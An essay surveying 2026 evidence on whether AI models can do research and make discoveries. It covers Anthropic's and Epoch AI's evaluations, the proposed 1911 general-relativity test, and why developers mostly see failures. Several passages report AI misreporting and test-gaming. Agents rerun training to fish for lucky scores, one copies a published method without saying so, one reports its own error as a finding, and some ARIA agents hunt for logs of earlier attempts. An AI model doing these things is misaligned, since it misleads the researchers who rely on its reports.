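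People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. That takes some judgment, but much less than research usually does, because an agent that picks a poor experiment soon gets a low score and can try something else.

The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. One plausible reason is that 800 hours of tuning against a single score will find methods that suit the particular small models used to produce that score. The agents were not graded on whether their methods work elsewhere, which is what a safety researcher would care about most.

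### What to do after a wrong turn

For the third measurement, Anthropic used real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended investigations, such as why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments where the researcher chose a direction that temporarily led the work off course. It then showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

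Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April.

The choice of moments favours the model. If a club player's chess moves were compared with a grandmaster's only in positions where the grandmaster blundered, the club player would often do better by not making the same mistake, and the grandmaster's play in the rest of the game would not count. Anthropic acknowledges that its comparison of human and model judgment is not like-for-like.

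It also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong. There the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two kinds, and a fraction d of them were detours, a model like Mythos Preview would beat the researcher in about

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

of cases. With one detour in every five decisions, that comes to 29 percent. The model would win half the time only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours, and nobody that unlucky would keep the job. This is a rough calculation, since the second set of moments favours the human in the same way that the first favours the model, and the 20 percent is a figure for several models together.

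Another weakness is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew the results of the researcher's choice but had to imagine the results of the model's. Reviewers of research ideas had the same problem, and they rated untried ideas too highly.

The improvement from 51 to 64 percent, about 17 more wins out of 129, is more informative than either percentage alone because all the models were tested on the same moments. Anthropic calls it an early signal, which seems about right.

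### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, gave models work that its own staff do and graded the results as it would grade a colleague's. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

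The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this still counts as failing the task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these submissions if they had come from a person.

In November, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

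Most failures in the research tasks were failures of judgment. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have helped much.

In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. A careful researcher would have raised the limit and started again, but Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

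Epoch's standard partly reflects its house style. One of Fable 5.1's failures was a cluttered chart, which is weak evidence about its ability to do science. The sample is also small, with 11 tasks from one organisation. Still, the people who marked the work would have had to use it, which is rarely true of a benchmark.

### Agents in charge of a whole project

Two other tests in 2026 gave agents a research question and let them work on their own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

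The agents did all the engineering without help, and the authors rejected both papers. The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs to find out why, and described what it found in an essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but then dropped those directions, sometimes based on poor or synthetic data, and had given up their most ambitious targets by the end of the first day. Neither made a fundamental change to its approach after that. When their own automated reviews pointed out flaws, they added caveats to their existing findings. Both stopped with over half of their main budget unspent.

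So these agents abandoned good approaches too early and bad ones too late. A person with the same programming skill but better judgment would probably have made much more progress.

The sample is only two papers. The reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several team members are publicly sceptical that AI will soon automate AI research. They disclose this, and they recruited collaborators who disagree with them. Some of those collaborators think the agents lacked creativity, while others think the agents had creative ideas but got stuck. A reader of the essay suggested that the software running the agents, rather than the models, might have caused some of the faults, such as poor budgeting.

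*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a firmer standard of comparison. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training language models, and compared their inventions with one from a recent paper that neither had seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip.

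Sol achieved 35 percent of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch adjusted for the extra time Sol's method took. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable's technique did not help. Both models hid these weak results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Results vary by chance from run to run, so even if a method is useless, the best of ten runs will typically score about one and a half standard deviations above the method's average.

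Carrying out the research is also an unsolved problem, at least when the work is a long and expensive training experiment. To check whether the earlier models had lacked only the idea, Epoch tested newer ones, which had probably read the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of the published method, without saying so, but still fell short of the original.

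### How both sets of results can be true

Epoch tested newer models than Anthropic did, so the age of the models cannot explain why Anthropic's figures look so much better. R&D World reports that Anthropic limits the public version of Fable 5 on AI research tasks for safety reasons, so outsiders may see less capability than the company does. But that can hardly explain a cluttered chart or the failures of OpenAI's models.

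Most of the difference lies in the tasks. In Anthropic's first two measurements, the agent got a score after each attempt, and its goal was to improve that score. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, has written that agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and "don't require that much novel ideation". The speed test fits this description. In Epoch's research reports, the model missed the most interesting result and had no score from which it could have learned this.

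A score alone is not enough, though. The agents that tried to invent a training method had a score but still failed. They had to beat a strong existing method, each attempt took a lot of resources, and the scores were noisy enough that agents could benefit from cheating. The speed test, by contrast, started from very inefficient code, which dozens of known tricks could each improve a little.

Anthropic and Epoch also set different standards. A model won one of Anthropic's 129 comparisons if it suggested something better than a choice that had already gone wrong, but it passed one of Epoch's tasks only if it met every requirement. Small failure rates add up across requirements, as they do across long chains of steps. A model with an 82 percent chance of meeting each of ten requirements will meet all ten only about one time in seven.

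Both sets of results are therefore consistent with a model that can do most steps of a research project very well but cannot yet be trusted to choose the steps or notice when one has failed. Such a model will be very useful to researchers who make those judgments themselves, but it will disappoint anyone who expects a finished paper.

### Is judgment one more skill?

Many researchers expect the human advantage in judgment to last. Anthropic says that people have this advantage for now, but suggests that AI systems may acquire "research taste" just as they acquired other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles.

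Some of the evidence supports this. Fable's average on Epoch's tasks rose by 17 points between the October and November reports, if the scores are comparable, while Astra's didn't change. Epoch had also dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Two earlier models gained speed mainly by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. When given a stronger starting solution, those two models couldn't improve it, but Fable could.

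The most direct test of taste comes from political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had 19 models propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a well-known paper by James Snyder, a leading figure in the field, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its research question more convincingly and which study would teach us more about something important.

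GPT-4 beat Snyder on research design 9 percent of the time. Almost all the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026 beat him more often than not, because they had learned to look for natural experiments, where an accident of history or law makes it possible to tell cause from coincidence. The models still mostly lost to him on the importance of the research question.

Most political scientists would also lose to Snyder's most cited papers, so the models' loss is not a poor result. The human graders' disagreement about which questions were good is more troubling. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in their field is a meaningful target at all. If it isn't, the models' low marks are weak evidence that they lack some ability, but it is also hard to see how training could improve them, because reinforcement learning needs a grade and the graders would give inconsistent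 ones.

AI research has clearer outcomes than politics. Hall and Myers cite P-Zero's estimate that models' "experimental research taste" in AI research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert's. The estimate is hard to reconcile with agents that mistake their own errors for findings, unless "taste" means several different things.

Language models have improved quickly at picking the next experiment, which gets feedback within hours or days, and at designing studies, which can be judged against known principles. There is much less evidence of progress at choosing new questions, whose value may not become clear for years. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, divides the tasks that involve taste more finely than the others because people disagree about them. It also warns against extrapolating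 from whatever is easiest to measure, and the measurable parts of judgment are the ones that have improved.

The claim that humans will keep their advantage in judgment goes well beyond the evidence, which covers only about four years of models and shows the advantage shrinking wherever anyone can measure it. The claim that models' judgment will improve as their other abilities have is also a guess. Anthropic concedes that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce this judgment.

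### If most progress is incremental

Anthropic's second reply is that ideas which change the direction of AI research, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This argument would hold even if models never acquired good taste.

Claude is good at this kind of work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes. That took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two or three days.

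How much this speeds up research as a whole depends on what is left for people to do. If a share s of the work stays at its old pace and the rest goes k times faster, the whole goes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic puts the share of the work that consists of setting direction in single digits. If s is 5 percent and everything else goes 10 times faster, research goes about 7 times faster, and even infinitely fast execution could not take it beyond 20. The shadow-evaluation team's essay uses the same law to argue for a small effect. If half of the work stays slow, a hundredfold speedup of the other half doesn't quite double the pace.

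The disagreement is mostly about s, which can grow. Anthropic has found that reviewing code is now a bottleneck because Claude writes so much of it, and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. When experiments are easy to run, a team that cannot decide between two can sometimes run both instead of relying on judgment. But experiments on large models use a lot of computing power, and no company has enough to run them all.

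The formula also counts only hours. A researcher might choose a direction in one afternoon, but a bad choice wastes everything the agents do over the next month, however fast they work.

A more serious objection is that incremental work needs judgment too, because fixing what breaks depends on recognising that it has broken. Astra's token limit and Fable's lucky reruns were small mistakes of the kind researchers make every week, and catching them didn't take genius. If agents build on results like these without a person to check them, the next increment starts from something false.

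The argument may still be good enough for AI companies that want faster progress, because people do check. It is weaker support for the claim that models make discoveries. The argument is that most research doesn't need novel insight, which Kuhn would have accepted about normal science, but this leaves open whether a model could supply the insight when research does need it.

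## Could a model trained on the knowledge of 1911 find general relativity?

In February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test of whether an AI system can have the rare kind of insight that changes a science. The system would be trained only on what people knew up to 1911, and would pass if it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Hassabis uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean the full range of human cognitive abilities. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports his view that a machine would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures itself, not just solve existing ones. By that standard, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough.

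The test has several versions. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes one in which a model has only knowledge from before 1901 and must arrive at the results of Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose using known breakthroughs in general.

### What Einstein had to supply

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, retraces Einstein's route from 1907 to 1915. It had roughly five steps.

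1. Einstein decided that Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing, although it fitted almost every observation. The one known misfit was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet called Vulcan. Einstein's objection was conceptual. Newton's gravity acts across empty space at once, while electricity and magnetism work through fields that take time to carry an effect.
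2. In 1907 he found a new principle. A person falling off a roof feels no gravity, and a person in a box that accelerates through empty space sees dropped objects "fall" just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that, locally, gravity and acceleration are equivalent. This explains why all bodies fall equally fast, and it implies that gravity bends light and slows clocks.
3. In 1912 he realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. In the new picture, a falling body follows the straightest possible path through curved spacetime.
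4. He then needed equations connecting curvature to matter. They had to count the energy of gravity itself as a source of gravity, and they had to agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak. In 1913 Grossmann wrote down an expression very close to the right one, but the two men rejected it because they wrongly thought it failed the comparison with Newton.
5. After two years with a worse theory, Einstein went back. In November 1915 he submitted four papers in four weeks. The third gave the correct orbit for Mercury, and the fourth contained the final equations:

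R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κT_ik

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, the right side describes the energy and momentum in it, and κ is a constant.

In 1907 Einstein published the principle in step 2, and in 1911 he returned to the bending of light in another paper. A model that had read the German physics journals up to 1911 would therefore start with the first two steps already done. A model in the 1901 version would not have these papers, so that version better tests whether a model can find a new principle.

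### Why repeat an old discovery

Everyone agrees that general relativity took insight, so if the model found it, people would not argue again about whether the result was routine. The 1911 cutoff is also supposed to guarantee that the model has not read the answer, which is impossible with an ordinary model.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how hard it is to hide a famous answer from a model. Physicists had two ways to explain why experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter. Einstein did without it. The researchers gave an open OpenAI model this pair of explanations and four other pairs, two of them invented, and asked which explanation in each pair reinterpreted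 the facts. The model chose correctly 87 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced all the names, it scored 48 percent, no better than guessing. But it still scored 100 percent on relativity, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever the variables are called.

### Too little text and too many leaks

Several teams have trained models only on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built one called TypewriterLM and tested it and competing models on historical events. The last column of the table below shows the share of events before each model's cutoff for which it could give the right year and some correct details.

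| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 5.6% |

These models are tiny by current standards, and the supply of old text limits how much they can improve. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Nobody would expect the original ChatGPT to derive general relativity, so if such a model failed, we would learn very little about today's frontier models.

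The text is also in poor condition. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only about 30 percent as efficiently from ordinary machine-read scans as from copies that people typed out. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but tends to insert modern facts.

Later knowledge also gets in by other routes. Talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and some about the United Nations. TypewriterLM could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a library catalogue that dates every volume of a journal by the year the journal began, so volumes from the 1960s were treated as text from before 1913. Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce later knowledge, because developers usually use a modern model to write or grade the examples. To limit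 this, Luo and colleagues accepted only answers built from words in a passage of the period, plus a short list of function words.

Checking for leaks is also difficult. One method measures the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from each year, which should drop after the cutoff if no later text leaked into the training data. Talkie shows this drop. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, reports a similar drop in models that were trained on later text, including one trained on a collection that contained the test document.

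Asking a model direct questions can reveal leaks only if the model remembers what it has read. TypewriterLM correctly recalled about one of 1,168 events from after its cutoff, but it recalled only 6.2 percent of the events from before the cutoff. If it remembers leaked events at the same rate, one correct answer suggests that around 16 of the later events had leaked.

Even a model trained on no text from after 1911 would be hard to grade if it failed, because almost no physicist alive then found general relativity either. Only Einstein did, and David Hilbert, who raced him to the final equations, was building on Einstein's ideas.

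### Pulses of light and a line of Python

The most direct attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, the project behind GPT-1900, by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He described experimental results to the model and asked it to explain them. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that wave theory cannot explain. According to 张, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like physics of the period but showed no understanding of how the phenomena were connected.

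The near miss is weaker evidence than it looks. Hla's notes for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describe reinforcement learning on this kind of puzzle, including the photoelectric effect. According to another note, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the project's standard base model had seen some text from after 1900. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the accelerating box, which supplied much of step 2.

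In a less ambitious test, Levine and colleagues asked models trained on text from before 1931 to write programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991. After seeing a few examples, the models solved some very simple problems. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, one of the models, talkie, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That takes some notion of an inverse, but finding a new theory is much harder.

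Researchers can avoid using old text by inventing worlds with unfamiliar laws. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, has agents experiment in simulated worlds and work out the hidden rules. This lets frontier models take part and gives examiners an exact answer to check against. Leaks are still possible, however, and in early runs some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting.

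### Zahavy's missing jump

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks that current language models would fail the test for a reason unrelated to how much text is available. The argument relies on three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. Deduction applies a rule. If all the beans in this bag are white and these beans came from the bag, then these beans are white. Induction finds a rule. If these beans came from the bag and are white, then probably all the beans in the bag are white. Abduction guesses an explanation. If the beans in the bag are white and so are these beans on the table, then perhaps the beans on the table came from the bag. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain a surprise as abduction.

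The argument then goes as follows.

1. Language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction.
2. Induction could not have produced general relativity. Newton's theory fitted the data so well that a system trained to reduce its errors would have had almost nothing to correct.
3. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction starts from principles, and the missing part was a principle.
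4. Einstein reached the principle by abduction, when he imagined what a falling person would feel.
5. A model that has only processed text has no bodily experience to imagine with, so it cannot make this "jump".

Zahavy concedes that a modern model might well derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions, and might also catch the 1913 error. To get further, Zahavy recommends connecting models to simulated worlds where they can act and see the results.

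An experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues lends some support to the second premise by showing that a system can fit data well without finding the law behind it. They trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law. 张 reports that the model learned something from the orbits, but the laws of gravity it picked up were wrong and differed from one planetary system to another.

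The 2026 proofs cast doubt on the first premise. Although a finished proof is a deduction, finding one requires guessing a construction that would make the theorem follow, and reasoning back from a wanted result to something that would account for it is very close to abduction. OpenAI's model did this when it invented the strange code in the Unique Games proof, as did Claude when it suggested theta lifts as a substitute for repeated zeros. According to 张, Mullainathan called an AI's refutation in May of an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, though it still drew on ideas in the literature.

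Zahavy restricts the claim about bodily experience to the physical sciences, but holds that the jump is necessary in every field. If models can make the jump in mathematics, they don't lack the ability altogether, and the case against them in physics depends on the fifth premise. That premise seems weak. Every physicist in 1907 knew what falling feels like, so the sensation can't explain why only one of them drew the conclusion. Zahavy also reports no experiment in which a model failed because it lacked bodily experience.

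The second premise holds up better. Each proof began with a problem that somebody had stated, and a failed attempt at a proof can be recognized as a failure. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Its list of November's results includes a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity, which is closer to what Einstein did. But no computer can certify that a physical theory is true.

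Einstein chose his own problem and worked on it for eight years, though almost no data gave him a reason to. Zahavy grants that an AI could notice the clash between Newton's physics and the theory of electromagnetism, much as it notices a bug in a program. Persisting with the problem may be harder for an AI. In an essay about Zahavy's paper, Ian Leslie suggests that great scientists often have deep convictions that push them towards explanations the data don't show. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested soon dropped their ambitious targets.

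### Facts that occur only once

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) use statistics to ask how often a model can be expected to produce something both new and true, given what it was trained on.

Their starting point is a formula known as the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species that she has caught only once. The estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species she has never caught is

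singletons / observations = 200 / 1,000 = 20 percent.

To see why, we can set aside each of the 1,000 butterflies in turn and check whether its species appears among the other 999. For 200 of them it does not, so the butterfly treated as "the next one" is a new species 20 percent of the time. Many singletons suggest that the sample is still missing some species.

Facts that occur exactly once in a model's training data are called singletons. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that the share of singletons sets a minimum error rate for a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true. If 20 percent of the model's observations are singletons, it must give about 20 percent of its probability to statements it has not seen. The proof assumes that nearly all unseen statements are false and that nothing distinguishes the true ones, so the model's output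 must be false nearly 20 percent of the time.

Under those assumptions a discovery is practically impossible. Uzunoglu and colleagues change them by adding a "frontier" of unseen statements that the known facts make plausible, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Let μ be the share of singletons and ρ the part of the model's unseen probability that it wastes on hopeless statements. With perfect calibration and plenty of data, the expected rate of discovery D satisfies

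α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ.

If μ is 20 percent, α is 0.1, and β and ρ are both 0.5, then between 1 and 10 percent of the model's statements should be discoveries. Both limits rise in proportion to μ. Nobody knows α or β for a real science, so the formula is much better at predicting whether the share of discoveries will rise or fall than at predicting the share itself.

### Materials and DNA from after the cutoff

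Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the prediction on problems whose answers appeared after the models' training cutoffs. This is a less ambitious version of the 1911 test, with a cutoff in 2024, and it works with modern models. In one task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of a crystal with its composition hidden, and had to name the exact formula. The correct formulas first appeared in a public database after November 2024. In the other, the model had to find the single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would give the DNA a specified activity in three kinds of human cell.

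The team trained two open models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, on sets of equal size in which the share of singletons ranged from 0 to 100 percent. For materials, a singleton was a combination of elements that occurred once in the set. Both models made more discoveries in both tasks as the share of singletons increased. With 16 tries per material, the OpenAI model found 21.3 percent of the formulas when there were no singletons, 22.5 percent when half the examples were singletons, and 27.8 percent when all were.

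More singletons usually mean more variety, which might have explained the result. So the team built sets of 10,000 examples that all used the same 5,000 combinations of elements and varied only how many combinations occurred once. Discoveries still rose with the number of singletons, but not when the model went through its training data three or five times. Repetition made the model's probabilities less accurate, especially in the sets with many singletons, which fits the theory. Singletons from the DNA data also helped with materials, but only when the model trained on materials as well.

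The effect is real but fairly small. A model with no singletons in its set still found more than a fifth of the formulas, so most of its ability must have come from elsewhere, presumably its original training and the clues in the question. When the team removed all the clues except the elements, the best score fell from 27.8 to 13.9 percent. Researchers may also have published some of the formulas before the database added them, so those formulas could have been in the models' training data. These are also discoveries only in a narrow sense, because finding the right formula from a list of properties is far from concluding that gravity is the curvature of spacetime.

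### Why discoveries come with errors

The theory also predicts the ratio of discoveries to errors. If each frontier statement a model proposes has probability p of being true, the model should make p/(1 − p) discoveries for every error. That is one discovery per error at p = ½, and one for every nine errors at p = 1/10. In the materials task, discoveries and errors rose together when the team tested models on unseen examples from the same version of the database used for training.

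This part of the theory is close to plain arithmetic, but it has a practical consequence for developers, who want models that don't make things up. A model that never stated anything its data left uncertain would make fewer errors but never propose a new material. Safe proposals, with p near 1, give a good ratio but are mostly incremental science.

Errors matter less in mathematics, where Lean can reject invalid proofs, than in physics. If a model trained on the knowledge of 1911 produced general relativity along with 999 mistaken theories of gravity, physicists would have to choose which to test. The eclipse measurements that made Einstein famous were not possible until 1919.

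## Why people who build and test models see mostly failures

If a model produces errors along with discoveries, the people who work with it every day have to deal with the errors. Jeremy Howard helped invent large language models in 2018, and a model now types about 90 percent of his new code. *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* excerpts a March 2026 podcast in which he says that several times a day he sees a model suddenly go from "incredibly clever" to "worse than stupid" and fail to grasp basic facts about how the world works.

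Howard thinks this happens when his research takes the model outside its training data. He compares it to fitting a curve to points on a graph. The curve may pass through the points, but beyond the last one it can go in any direction. He grants that models are good at combining ideas within the data, and he thinks Boden might be shocked at how far combination goes when a system can draw on everything people have written.

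Howard's example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler without access to any existing compiler's code. But the work of Chris Lattner, who created the most widely used C compiler, appeared many times in Claude's training data. According to Howard, Claude's version repeats a design choice of Lattner's that Lattner now considers a mistake and that no other compiler shares. When Howard asks a model to design something new, it offers something that looks similar on the surface, which is often what he is trying to get away from.

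Howard had also heard from mathematicians that AI solutions to Erdős problems combined closely related existing results. That may have been fair in March, but it fits October's Unique Games proof much less well, because specialists have found no source for the proof's strange code.

### Unfamiliar work or missing context

A reader of Howard's remarks objected that "outside the training data" means very little if "inside" covers anything a model could produce by recombining what it has read. People can always call a task "outside" after a model fails at it, but that explains nothing unless they can say beforehand which tasks will fail.

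The same reader blames the model's lack of context about exactly what the researcher wants, which approaches she has already tried, and why she thinks they failed. Claude does remarkable work when the reader writes all this out at length, but it usually gets stuck on something irrelevant when it has to find the context itself.

If missing context is the problem, failures should become much rarer as the researcher writes down more of what she knows. If Howard is right, the extra background should help much less, because the task is still unfamiliar. Each view has experienced supporters, but Howard and the reader each rely on their own work, and neither reports a controlled comparison.

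The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her collaborators tested language models on letter puzzles that were only slightly unfamiliar. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ijk" should become "ijl", but the answer changes if the alphabet is in a different order. They found that such changes exposed weaknesses in the models. This method is useful because the experimenter decides in advance what counts as unfamiliar.

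A software engineer who once shared Howard's view later proposed on the same forum that the problem lies partly with experts, who pay more attention to the remaining flaws as models improve and so underestimate both past and future progress.

### Trying tasks at the limit

Developers rarely pick tasks at random. They have little reason to test a model on something it obviously can or can't do.

Suppose task difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a model solves every task below its limit, L, and none above it. It then fails (100 − L) percent of all tasks. But a developer who tries only tasks within 10 points of L sees the model fail half of them, wherever L is, because half of those tasks are above L.

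| Model's limit | Tasks the developer tries | Failures she sees | Failures over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 to 50 | 50% | 60% |
| 90 | 80 to 100 | 50% | 10% |

The model has gone from failing most tasks to solving nine out of ten, but the developer sees it fail as often as before. With the weaker model, she sees slightly fewer failures than someone who picks tasks at random. She can still detect the progress if she records how hard her tasks were, but not if she only remembers how often the model failed.

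Real models don't have such a sharp limit, since they fail some easy tasks and solve some very hard ones. But people who design tests do something close to this on purpose, as Epoch AI did when it dropped its chart-making task. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic left out tests with a maximum score because they no longer distinguished between recent models. A test that every model passes can't be used to compare them, so people keep using the tests that models still fail.

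Selection can also hide failures. OpenAI's staff could see about 3,600 failed attempts behind the October release, while most outsiders saw the 372 results. Someone who gives a model only the jobs it is known to do well will also see few failures, and may overestimate it.

### Forgetting what works

When a model can do a task reliably, people hand the task over and stop thinking about it. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase.

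Suppose a developer gives a model 100 tasks in a week, 80 of them routine and 20 at the limit of what it can do. If it completes all the routine tasks and fails half of the hard ones, its failure rate is 10 percent. But the routine tasks took her a few seconds each, while the failures may have taken a whole afternoon. If she remembers only the 20 hard tasks, she will think the model fails half the time.

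Rising expectations also change what people count as a failure. In 2023, a program that ran after two corrections was impressive. A developer who now expects programs to run the first time will call the same result a failure, even if she tries the same tasks as before and remembers every one.

There is a little evidence on whether expectations distort comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of the surveyed staff rated Opus 4.6's improvement over Opus 4.5 as larger than the previous step, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. In this case, their impression agreed with the company's test of speeding up training code, where the earlier step was also proportionally larger. The ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that staff had become harder to impress.

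### Mistakes no colleague would make

Models sometimes make mistakes that look absurd, which experts seldom do. One of Howard's readers was discussing the complexity of strings with Claude, where a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Claude said that a random string and a crystal have the same complexity. A crystal needs only a short program because it repeats one pattern, while a random string needs a program about as long as itself. The reader admitted that the conversation had probably been confusing, but this difference is one of the first things a student learns about the subject.

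The Mythos Preview report gives more examples. A user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. Claude said yes, then said no, quoting outdated documentation from memory, and explained each answer confidently. When the user asked for a test, a single call showed that the interface does accept them. In another session, Claude mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and announced that the run had finished.

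When a person makes an absurd mistake, we usually conclude that they don't understand the subject and that we can't trust their harder work either. This is reasonable for people, because someone who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always do elementary mathematics. A language model's abilities are much less strongly correlated, so an absurd mistake is weaker evidence about the rest of its work.

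Absurd mistakes can make a model's work take longer to check. A reviewer who checks an expert's proof can spend most of her time on the difficult steps, but if errors can turn up anywhere, she has to check everything. So one absurd error may be a good reason to trust a model less, but not to think it incapable of a discovery.

These mechanisms are all plausible, and the arithmetic of the selection effect follows from its assumptions, but how much any of them affects real developers is conjecture. A company could measure this by recording every task its staff give a model, having someone else rate the difficulty and check the result, and then asking the staff how often they think the model failed. The evidence so far is less direct and comes mostly from surveys, with some from records of everyday use.

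### Sixteen answers from Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic needed to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, because its safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

The survey asked whether, after three months of work on the software and tools around it, the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher in the respondent's field. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different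 threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

Staff mostly complained about the model's judgment. They said it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and missed consequences of its changes that the tests didn't cover. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job. With some guidance, it sometimes finished in less than a day work that would take an entry-level researcher a week.

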